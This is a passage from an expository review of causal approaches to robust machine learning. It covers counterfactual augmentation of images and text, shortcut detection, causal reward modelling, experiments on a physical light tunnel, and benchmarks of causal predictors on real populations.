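| Invariant risk minimisation, best result | 59.8 | 78.9 | 76.8 |
| With counterfactual images | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |

The generator can use each noise vector once to produce fresh interventional images, or reuse it with different labels to produce counterfactual ones. Sauer and Geiger found that reuse gave better classifiers, as one would expect from the linear model, where the noise cancels.

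They had to tell the classifier that shape was the right factor, but data from several sources can help check such a choice. They trained one classifier for each factor and tested all three in sources where colour matched the digit 90%, 95% or 100% of the time. The shape classifier scored about 85% in every source, while the background classifier's accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

The benefit was smaller on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. An ordinary classifier was 7.3 points less accurate when objects appeared on random backgrounds than on backgrounds typical of their class. Counterfactual training reduced this gap by 4 points, to 3.3. However, 2.8 of those 4 points came from lower accuracy on the typical backgrounds, and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on the random ones.

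In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2021), Mao, Cha and colleagues use a different graph, in which a hidden common cause affects both the label and nuisance factors such as background and viewpoint. This is why photographs of ladles often include a hand. The nuisance factors and the object's features together produce the image. Intervening on the nuisance factors would remove the arrow from the common cause to them.

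To imitate interventional data, Mao and colleagues used BigGAN, an existing image generator. The main directions of variation in its hidden layers correspond to changes such as rotation, scale and background, and these changes look much the same in every class. They edited generated images by moving a random distance along 60 of these directions, with the distance chosen independently of the class. They also used style transfer to apply some of the changes to real photographs.

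The main test was ObjectNet, a set of photographs that avoids the usual backgrounds and viewpoints. The larger of two networks scored 39.4%, more than 9 points above the published benchmark. But ordinary changes to the training images, such as rotation and colour shifts, alone raised accuracy from 30.0% to 37.4%, so the generated interventions added only 2 points. Adding unsteered BigGAN images to the same training lowered accuracy to 36.4%. A generator reproduces the correlations in its training data, so adding its ordinary output doesn't help break them.

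Mao and colleagues also offer a theorem for choosing between interventions. It bounds the probability of a label y if someone set the image to x, given an intervention z:

P(y, x | z) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(y, x | z) + 1 − P(x | z)

The distance between the bounds is 1 − P(x | z), so interventions that make real images more probable give tighter bounds. But any particular image has a tiny probability, so the bounds are still almost 1 apart. The theorem is useful for ranking interventions, but it guarantees very little about the resulting classifier.

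More recent work often edits real images with diffusion models. *Causality-aligned Prompt Learning via Diffusion-based Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses a classifier to guide the search for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. This is risky if the classifier relies on a shortcut, because the smallest edit that changes its prediction may only alter the shortcut. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds a teacher, either a person or a network trained on data without the shortcut, to compare each original image with its edited version and keep or discard the pair. A control teacher that decides at random is used to check that any improvement comes from the feedback and not just from having more images.

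### Rewritten text

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit film reviews. The editors had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Some replaced adjectives, while others hinted at sarcasm or changed "3 stars" to "8 stars". Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

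A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on edited ones. Training on the originals and their edited versions together raised these scores to 83.7% and 87.3%. Training on as many unedited reviews as the combined set contained gave 85.1% and 54.3%. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" had predicted sentiment in the original reviews, but the editors did not change them, so in the combined set these words occurred equally often with both labels.

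The edited test reviews came from the same procedure as the edited training reviews, so reviews from other sources are a better test. BERT trained on the pairs was 85.1% accurate on Amazon reviews and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0% and 85.3% when trained on the same number of unedited reviews.

Later results were mixed. Joshi and He (2021) explain why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Flipping the label removes the predictive value of every unedited feature, including features that are real evidence. If editors always reverse a sentence by inserting "not", the classifier learns to look for "not" and ignores the other words that could have changed the label.

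They show this in a linear model with reliable features and one group of spurious features. In the version with all variances at 1, the two groups are equally informative in training. Let p be the share of the reliable signal that comes from features the editors change. If p = 1, the edits recover the robust predictor. If p is smaller, the average squared difference from the robust predictor's output, once the spurious features are random, is

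(1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Without edits, it is 1/6. At p = 0.25 the formula gives 0.3, so training on the edited pairs is worse than not editing. Joshi and He put the break-even point at about 0.77, but the formula above, which follows from their stated assumptions, gives 0.5.

The same problem appears in real edits. A language model was trained on sentence pairs from SNLI, where Gardner and colleagues found that many single words predict the label. Each training set had 1,400 examples and contained either ordinary pairs or original pairs plus edited versions, all with one type of edit. The table shows percentage accuracy on test sets for three types of edit.

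| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.16 | 74.94 | 69.25 |
| Word replaced | 79.70 | 68.61 | 66.00 |
| Words inserted | 67.83 | 79.30 | 55.00 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.14 | 76.43 | 66.75 |

Training on insertions improved performance on insertions but lowered it by 14 points on negation. When Joshi and He included more types of edit in a training set of fixed size, accuracy rose on a different collection of sentence pairs. This helped more than collecting more edits of the usual kind. Edited data gave better results than ordinary data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. The benefit also depended on the model. In a separate comparison, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa, a more extensively pretrained model, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

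Several later methods therefore aim for variety. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) retrieves naturally occurring text for a language model to use in its edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allows larger rewrites, which in some settings worked better than the human edits. In *CATfOOD* (2023), questions written by language models improved question answering on new kinds of text, but the best language model depended on the text.

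### Testing a classifier with edits

Edits can also show whether a trained classifier uses a suspected shortcut. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for shortcuts and the test. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A statistical filter keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For each remaining pattern, one language model edits texts to remove it without changing the correct label, and another checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the pattern counts as a shortcut the classifier uses.

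On MNLI, another set of labelled sentence pairs, the search began with 625 candidates and selected ten. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Removing high word overlap between the two sentences lowered the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the pattern defined overlap.

The pattern with the strongest association in the data failed the test for both models. It consists of "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. But the reported average drop was 7.4 points, well past the threshold, so the pattern must have failed on significance. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and there may have been too few examples to detect an effect.

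On film reviews, the filter selected words such as "stupid" and "excellent", but none of the ones tried passed the editing test. The classifier may still use these words, because the test only measures whether it depends on a word beyond the sentiment the word conveys. An edit has to keep a negative review negative, so it can remove "stupid" only if the rest of the review still expresses the same opinion.

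Ravuru and Srivastava also used the confirmed patterns to divide the comments in the CivilComments toxicity data into groups, then retrained BERT's last layer on equal numbers from each group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for the same method with hand-labelled groups. Their search had found terms for six of the eight demographic groups in the dataset without using the group labels, but missed "male" and "female".

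They also ran the search, without the editing test, on comparisons between language model answers. Length and formatting were common patterns there, and a reward model trained on such comparisons could learn to use them.

### Reward models

A reward model is a classifier that scores a language model's answers, usually after training on pairs in which someone preferred one answer to the other. Developers use the scores to train the language model, so if the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the language model will learn to write long answers.

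*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) proposes a training method called Crome. Its causal graph divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. The answer's true quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes. Crome doesn't require a list of the spurious attributes, which may be numerous and unknown.

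A language model first identifies the causal attributes that matter for a question. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model is trained to score the better version higher. These pairs alone could still teach the reward model a shortcut. For example, if the clearer version is always longer, the reward model could learn to reward length instead of clarity.

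Crome therefore also takes pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, and attaches an unrelated question to each pair. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the correct label is a tie, even though one answer is longer. The loss for a tie is lowest when the reward model gives both answers the same score. This counteracts a general preference for length, but the model could still learn to score off-topic answers equally while favouring longer answers when they are relevant.

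The table gives accuracy in per cent on RewardBench, a standard set of answer comparisons, for reward models built on the language model Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the training data.

| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
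| Crome | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |

Across three language models and two ways of building the reward model, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's. Crome's gains in safety were consistent, but it scored lower than RRM on hard chat in three of the six comparisons.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested the methods on answers changed in ways that should not affect their quality, such as paraphrasing or irrelevant additions. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on unaltered answers, while RRM's was 21.5% lower. Much of Crome's lead on altered answers therefore comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered ones.

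### Where edits go wrong

An edit can accidentally change the correct label. In a check of 100 edits that UNMASK had accepted, 94 preserved it. If the other six had each moved the classifier from certainty to the opposite answer, they would have lowered the average probability of the original label by 6 points, twice the threshold for concluding that a classifier uses a pattern. The average drops for the nine patterns that BERT used ranged from 6.7 to 15 points, so such edits could account for much of the smallest drops.

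The risk is greater where the suspected shortcut is close to the target. One of UNMASK's patterns for toxic comments is the presence of insults such as "idiot", and removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points. Some of those comments may really have become less toxic. Comments also often contained several patterns, which the main version of the test removed together, so the drop can overstate the effect of any one of them. Srivastava and colleagues similarly worried that paraphrasing an answer can change its quality along with its style, which is one reason they attached an unrelated question instead.

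Edits can also leave traces. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time. A classifier that recognises edited reviews could ignore the word "horror" in them and keep relying on it in the originals, without making more training errors. The better results on Amazon and Yelp reviews suggest that this was not the main effect. Sauer and Geiger suspect that their classifier still depended on backgrounds partly because generated images differ from real photographs.

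Editors' habits can create a new shortcut or strengthen an old one. In the sentence pairs that Joshi and He studied, negation words already tended to appear in contradictions, and editors often used negation to produce contradictions. On pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data.

Other failures come from a wrong or missing causal graph. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text instructions don't specify which attributes cause which, so an image model relies on correlations in its training data, and even small edits can change other things. If we asked such a model to clear the inflammation from an X-ray, it might remove the fluid too. The original and edited images would then differ in both attributes, preserving the association the pair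 was supposed to break.

Building the graph into the generator avoids this only if the graph fits the images. Sauer and Geiger note that their division into object and background does not work for scenes with several objects or for medical images. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) adds that such a fixed design does not extend to cases with an unknown number of underlying factors.

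The graph also determines whether a person can label an edited example by inspecting it. This is possible when the label describes what is in the input, as with sentiment or a visible object. But if the label is an effect of the input, such as the number of "helpful" votes a review receives, someone would have to publish the edited review and count the votes to learn its label.

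## Tests on a physical device and on naturally differing populations

To make resampled photographs and edited reviews, researchers decide what should change and then build examples to match. Data from real systems are closer to the data a classifier is used on in practice. On a laboratory device, we can set the variables ourselves, so we know what changed, but the device is much simpler than a hospital. Surveys and medical records describe real people in different regions and groups, but nobody knows exactly what differs between the groups. So far, results on whether causal knowledge improves prediction have differed between these two kinds of data.

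### A tunnel with a lamp and sensors

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, present two computer-controlled machines they built to test causal methods. One is a wind tunnel with fans and barometers. The other is a light tunnel with a lamp whose red, green and blue light can each be adjusted. The light passes through two polarisers on rotating frames, and sensors measure its intensity before, between and after them. The amount that gets through both polarisers is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between them, so it falls to 41% of its maximum at 50° and to zero at 90°. Apart from camera images, the light tunnel records 41 variables, and the computer can set 32 of them.

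Much of the causal graph comes from known physics. Gamella and colleagues drew an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first alters later measurements of the second, and they checked the graph with randomised experiments. They warn that a missing arrow doesn't rule out an effect, and that unmeasured influences can affect several sensors at once. In the wind tunnel, for example, a change in the weather shifts the readings of every barometer.

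One of their tests agrees closely with the theory of stable predictors. They used linear regression to predict the first light sensor's reading from a growing number of variables, and then changed the lamp, the sensor settings or a polariser. The model that used only the causes (the three lamp settings) had the most stable error. Models with more variables were more accurate on data like the training data but less accurate when a change affected one of the added variables.

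Recovering the graph from data was difficult even on this simple device. Two standard methods found the strong, linear effects of the lamp but did poorly on those of the polarisers and some weaker lights. A third method, applied to measurements over time from the wind tunnel, did about as well as random guessing, even though it was designed for this kind of data.

### An opponent who chooses the settings

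Kühne and colleagues used the light tunnel for a game in which an opponent reacts to a trained predictor. The target Y is 1 if the first infrared sensor reads above 12,500. The predictor does not receive that reading. Its seven inputs are the three lamp settings and the infrared and visible-light readings from the second and third sensor pairs.

To create a shortcut, the computer measured Y and then adjusted the equipment near the third pair according to the result. In the first of three training environments, it made no adjustment. In the second, whenever Y was 1, it switched on a small infrared light above the third pair at brightness 20 and rotated a polariser to 50°. In the third, it used a brightness of 8 and an angle of 20°. The added light raises the third infrared reading, while the rotation lowers both readings in that pair. Together, these effects made the third infrared sensor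 a very good predictor of Y in training, although Y caused its reading through a mechanism that someone could change.

The opponent chose from 49 environments, each with its own brightness and angle, to make the average prediction as low as possible. In some of them the adjustments happened when Y was 0, which reverses the pattern in training. The opponent could choose only from the environments closest to a reference environment that resembled the training data. Kühne and colleagues report results with 1, 2, 5, 12 or 24 environments allowed.

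Each predictor was trained on 10,000 examples from each training environment. The opponent could lower the average output of only the predictor that used all seven columns, and that predictor had the highest error when the opponent could choose from many environments. A predictor that used only the lamp settings was robust to the opponent but less accurate than predictors that also used the second pair of sensors.

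Kühne and colleagues also built a predictor that did not rely on a graph. They searched all 128 subsets of the seven columns for those that predicted Y well and passed a test of invariance across the three training environments. The only subset that passed consisted of the lamp settings and the second pair of sensors. Whenever the opponent had five or more environments to choose from, this predictor tied for the lowest error with a predictor that they had given the same columns directly.

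Some of this stability follows from the design. Kühne and colleagues reused the same 1,000 lamp settings and values of Y in all 49 environments, so the error of the lamp-only predictor could not change. The limits also kept the opponent away from the harshest environments. Among the 24 closest to the reference, only five reverse either adjustment, all at the weakest strength on the list. Fairly modest changes were therefore enough to make the seven-column predictor fail.

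The training data also favoured the search for an invariant subset, because the three environments differed in exactly the equipment that the opponent later controlled. If the opponent had instead been able to place a light above the second pair of sensors, the training data would have contained no sign of that risk, and the selected predictor would probably have failed.

### The mistake in the graph

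The lamp-only predictor came from a causal graph. If we assume the published arrows are complete and add the effect of Y on the third pair, the stable blanket of Y (the columns that remain safe when interventions act on some of Y's effects) contains only the lamp settings. The same graph implies that the infrared sensors are independent of one another given the lamp settings.

Kühne and colleagues tested this on the training data and rejected it in most environments at the 1% level, with the same result for the visible-light sensors. They suspect that something unmeasured, such as background light, reaches all the sensors. The second pair would then contain information about background light, which also affects the first infrared sensor and therefore Y. A predictor can use the second pair safely because the opponent could not interfere with it. With this hidden influence added to the graph,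 the stable blanket consists of the lamp settings and the second pair, the same columns the search had selected.

This mistake reduced accuracy but not robustness, since the graph left out a source of information that happened to be safe. A graph that failed to show that interventions could reach the third pair would have been more dangerous, because its stable blanket could have included readings that the opponent controlled.

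### When the target's own equation changes

In this game the opponent could not change how the lamp affected the first sensor, and the theory of stable predictors likewise assumes that the target's equation stays the same. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, drop that assumption. Their method needs unlabelled examples from the new environment and at least one effect of the target whose own mechanism has not changed.

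The pneumonia example shows how it works. Suppose that people exposed to a germ have an average temperature of 39°C if their lungs are inflamed and 37°C if they are not. A new strain then inflames lungs more often but causes the same fever when it does. In a city with the new strain, exposed people have an average temperature of 38.2°C. If p is the share with inflamed lungs, then

39p + 37(1 − p) = 38.2

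which gives p = 0.6. We have learned the new probability of inflammation without diagnosing anyone in the city. The two averages, 39 and 37, come from labelled training data, and the 38.2 comes from unlabelled data. With more than two classes, the same idea requires more effects of the target and leads to a system of equations.

Goddard and Xiang report that their method outperformed standard classifiers and existing invariance-based methods on simulated data and on the light tunnel, including when interventions changed the target's mechanism. The calculation fails if the new strain also causes a higher or lower fever, or if the average temperatures of the two classes are too close together. It also needs a group of patients from the new city, because it uses their average temperature.

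### Sixteen tasks on real populations

The best-known test on natural data was much less favourable to causal prediction. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has a training population and a new population. In one, a classifier trained on people elsewhere in the United States predicts whether people in New England have a high income.

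Since nobody knows the true graphs, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse effect is hard to defend. Their wider set, "arguably causal", adds features that may affect the target or that both affect it and are affected by it. A feature is anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it.

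The diabetes task uses 25 features from a health survey of about 1.4 million people. The classifier is trained on white respondents and tested on respondents of other races.

| Group | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Added in the arguably causal set (13) | Weight, diet, exercise, alcohol, income, mental health and others |
| Anti-causal (6) | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, a recent cholesterol check, health insurance |
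| Other (2) | State of residence, survey year |

The middle group is necessary for variables like weight, because obesity raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. Sorting the variables involves a lot of judgement. For example, marital status counts as a cause because research has linked marital stress to diabetes.

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained methods based on decision trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed to withstand changes in the data. Eight tasks had more than one suitable training population, so on those they could also train invariant risk minimisation and other causal methods. They tuned each method using only data from the training population. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

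Classifiers that used all the features had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, in both the training and new populations, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. The arguably causal set was also more accurate than the causal set on all 16. The loss of accuracy between populations was significantly smaller with all the features on seven tasks. It was smaller with the causal set only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the classifier gave nearly every patient the same answer.

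The range of accuracies varied greatly between tasks. The table lists the values marked on the axes of four plots by Nastl and Hardt. These values show roughly where the results for all the feature sets lie.

| Task | New population | Accuracy in training population | Accuracy in new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Races other than white | 87.2–87.8% | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | No high school diploma | 96.6–97.4% | 95–96% |
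| High income | New England | 70–80% | 60–80% |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 90–96% | 87–89% |

For diabetes, the choice of features changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. A program that always answers "no diabetes" loses 4.7 points in the new population because diabetes is more common there. The losses plotted for this task are between about 4 and 5 points, so most of the loss probably comes from the higher rate of diabetes rather than from shortcuts.

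Accuracy is also a crude measure when the target is rare. On seven of the 16 tasks, classifiers with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label. Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, and their conclusions held.

On the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run causal learning methods, none of these methods did better than ordinary methods trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes in the data rarely found any. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only the features found in every invariant subset, returned causes on only one of six tasks. Another algorithm classified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, but Nastl and Hardt consider high blood pressure an effect.

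They also checked whether a few wrongly sorted features could explain the findings. They removed or added features one at a time and, on 14 tasks, tried 500 random subsets. No subset clearly outperformed the full set except on the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. On that task, removing the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, raised accuracy at new schools. That skill is almost certainly a cause of whether the answer is right, but the mix of skills differed considerably between schools. A classifier may have learned little about skills that were rare in its training schools, which would make a true cause unhelpful in practice.

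### Mild changes

Nastl and Hardt emphasise that these results don't contradict the theorems, which concern the worst case. Each of the 16 tasks has one new population, and nobody chose it to make a particular classifier fail, whereas the opponent in the light tunnel looked for an environment that would.

Nastl and Hardt tested how the strength of a shift matters in a simulation with causes, effects and confounders of a target. They trained classifiers on 1,000 examples and then shifted some of the variables by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Classifiers that used all the features did best in almost every case. Those that used only the causal features did better only when the shift was strong and affected only the target's effects. The earlier five-column example had a similar threshold for the strength of the shift.

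In the real tasks, however, it is hard to measure how mild the shift is. In one task, the classifier is trained on US citizens to predict whether a household's income is at least three times the poverty line, then tested on non-citizens. Always giving the more common answer scores 21.6 points lower on non-citizens than on citizens, so the two populations differ a lot in how common the target is. The theory, though, depends on how much the relation between the target and its effects has changed, and either difference can be large while the other is small.

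### Missing causes

The guarantee for causal predictors also requires the features to include all direct causes of the target. The strict set for diabetes contains four features and leaves out weight and diet, and the survey data have no column for genetic risk. In two of the tasks based on intensive-care records, Nastl and Hardt classified five of the 7,491 features as causal.

Adding more probable causes helped on all 16 tasks, as we would expect if missing causes are part of the problem. This result is not conclusive, because the arguably causal set is also much larger and includes features that the target affects in return.

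Some features that aren't causes may stand in for missing causes. Removing state of residence from the features used to predict high blood pressure lowered accuracy in the new population. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the state contains information about people's economic circumstances. Removing the hospital had a similar effect on predictions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, perhaps because different hospitals treat patients with different risks.

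The second pair of sensors in the light tunnel may have worked in the same way. These sensors did not affect the target, but they provided information about an unmeasured influence on it. This comparison is an inference, and it is limited because Kühne and colleagues knew that their opponent could not manipulate the sensors, while nobody can be sure that a state's economy will be the same next year.

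### Effects that nobody set

Some effects of the target may also have been safe to use. A stable blanket includes the effects that interventions don't reach. For example, if diabetes raises blood pressure in the same way in every population, a classifier should use blood pressure. Nastl and Hardt did not test stable blankets, so applying the theory to their data is an inference.

One of Nastl and Hardt's results does fit, however. On the five tasks with clearly anti-causal features, classifiers using only those features did no better in the training population than always giving the same answer, and on two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new population. Yet adding the anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new population on all five tasks. Nastl and Hardt call this astounding, but a small calculation shows how it can happen.

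Suppose that 13% of people have diabetes, and that high blood pressure occurs in 75% of people with diabetes and 35% of the rest. Someone with high blood pressure then has a 24% chance of having diabetes. The best guess is still "no", so blood pressure alone cannot improve accuracy. But if a person's other features give a 40% chance, and blood pressure is independent of those features given diabetes, a high reading multiplies the odds by 75/35 and raises the chance to 59%. The best guess changes to "yes".

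The stable-blanket explanation has a problem, though. The populations in the diabetes task differ by race, and Nastl and Hardt classified race as a cause of high blood pressure when they sorted the features for predicting it. The difference between the populations therefore acts directly on blood pressure, so the stable blanket would exclude blood pressure.

Blood pressure could still be useful if the change is small. Suppose that in the new population it is high in 80% of people with diabetes and 45% of the rest. A high reading then raises the person's chance of diabetes from 40% to 54%. A classifier trained on the first population would report 59%, which is too high, but both figures are above 50%, so it would still choose the more likely answer. On this account, the full feature set succeeded partly because the relations changed too little to affect most answers, even for features that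 the theory rules out.

Anti-causal features also cannot explain all 16 results. Nastl and Hardt identified them in only five tasks, but using every feature was also best in the other 11. Some two-way features, such as weight, may actually be effects of the target, but missing causes seem more likely to explain the results in most of those 11 tasks.

The equation that determines the target may also differ between populations. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists generally don't expect causal relations to be universal. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee but much less in California. If race, region or insurance affects the target through unrecorded variables, training a classifier on all the recorded causes doesn't guarantee that it will be robust across populations.

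They offer one more explanation, which doesn't involve causes. If two populations contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome in both, then the best classifier for one population is also the best for the other. In that case, all the features together form an invariant set, and leaving any out can only discard information.

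### Earlier results on images

Researchers had already found that methods designed for new populations often fail to beat ordinary training (ERM). In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noted that published results were hard to compare because studies used different datasets, networks and ways of tuning. They built a common test called DomainBed, with seven datasets that each combine data from several sources, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing the final model. When they implemented ERM carefully, it matched or exceeded the best results on every dataset.

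The rule for choosing the final model matters because most of these methods require setting the strength of a penalty. Researchers could find the best strength with validation data from the new source, but such data may not exist in real use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it specifies how to make this choice. Several of the favourable results for causal methods on images and text depended on tuning with data from the test conditions.

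Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, attribute the failure of domain generalization to the small number of training sources. The theory behind many methods assumes that the sources are numerous and varied enough to cover everything a classifier might meet, which nobody can verify with only a few sources. The methods can also violate a necessary condition for success, that the classifier's representation keeps all the information about the stable features.

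For example, suppose inflamed lungs are more common at one hospital than at another, and a penalty requires the representations from the two hospitals to have the same distribution. A representation that showed inflammation clearly would have different distributions at the two hospitals, so the network can reduce the penalty by discarding evidence of inflammation. Vuong and colleagues argue that ensembles, which combine several networks, help preserve such information, and they cite ensemble methods' large improvements over ERM. Their own method adjusts the penalty to keep the information and did best in all their experiments.

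### What a benchmark can detect

If using every feature is best on all 16 tasks, they may be unable to show the benefit of avoiding shortcuts. In the earlier example with two cues, A's cue is right 80% of the time in every population. B's cue is right 90% of the time in training and a fraction q of the time in the new population. A classifier that follows B's cue therefore scores q in the new population, and one that follows A's cue scores 80%.

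| How often B's cue is right in the new population | Score when following B's cue | Score when following A's cue |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |

In the first row, the classifier that relies on the shortcut does better in both populations. If we compared many classifiers on such a benchmark, those that had learned B's cue more thoroughly would do better on both the old and the new data, even though that cue fails badly when someone sets B by coin toss. Following A's cue would do better only in populations where B's cue is right less than 80% of the time.

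The training sources in a benchmark can also determine whether a method looks fragile or robust. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates this with coloured digits. In two of the standard sources, colour usually goes with the correct label, and in a third the relation is reversed. Existing methods scored well on the first two but poorly on the reversed source. Adding another source with the usual relation left this gap in place, while adding one with a reversed relation largely removed it.

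Nastl and Hardt conclude that supporters of causal methods have to produce real benchmarks on which the methods succeed. This is reasonable, but anyone who proposes such a benchmark would also need to justify its choice of populations. Anyone who searches for populations in which shortcuts fail will eventually find some, and they may not resemble those on which a classifier will be used. The light tunnel has a similar limitation. Its sensors are real, but Kühne and colleagues programmed the relation between the target and the third pair.

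In some real cases, a strong association would break. Nastl and Hardt describe a study that used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Patients with a history of asthma died less often than others because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A classifier trained on these records would rate them as low risk, and sending them home would take away the treatment that had protected them.

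Choosing causal features would not be enough to solve this problem. Asthma affects survival partly through the treatment it leads to, so it is a cause and would stay in the model. Sending patients home is an intervention on the treatment, and a graph would have to include the treatment to show that this intervention will change the association between asthma and survival.

Their other example is a database of intensive-care records. Classifiers trained on data from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the hospital changed its record system in 2008, because the new system recorded measurements differently. The classifiers remained surprisingly accurate when researchers first grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that different ways of recording the same measurement counted as one feature.
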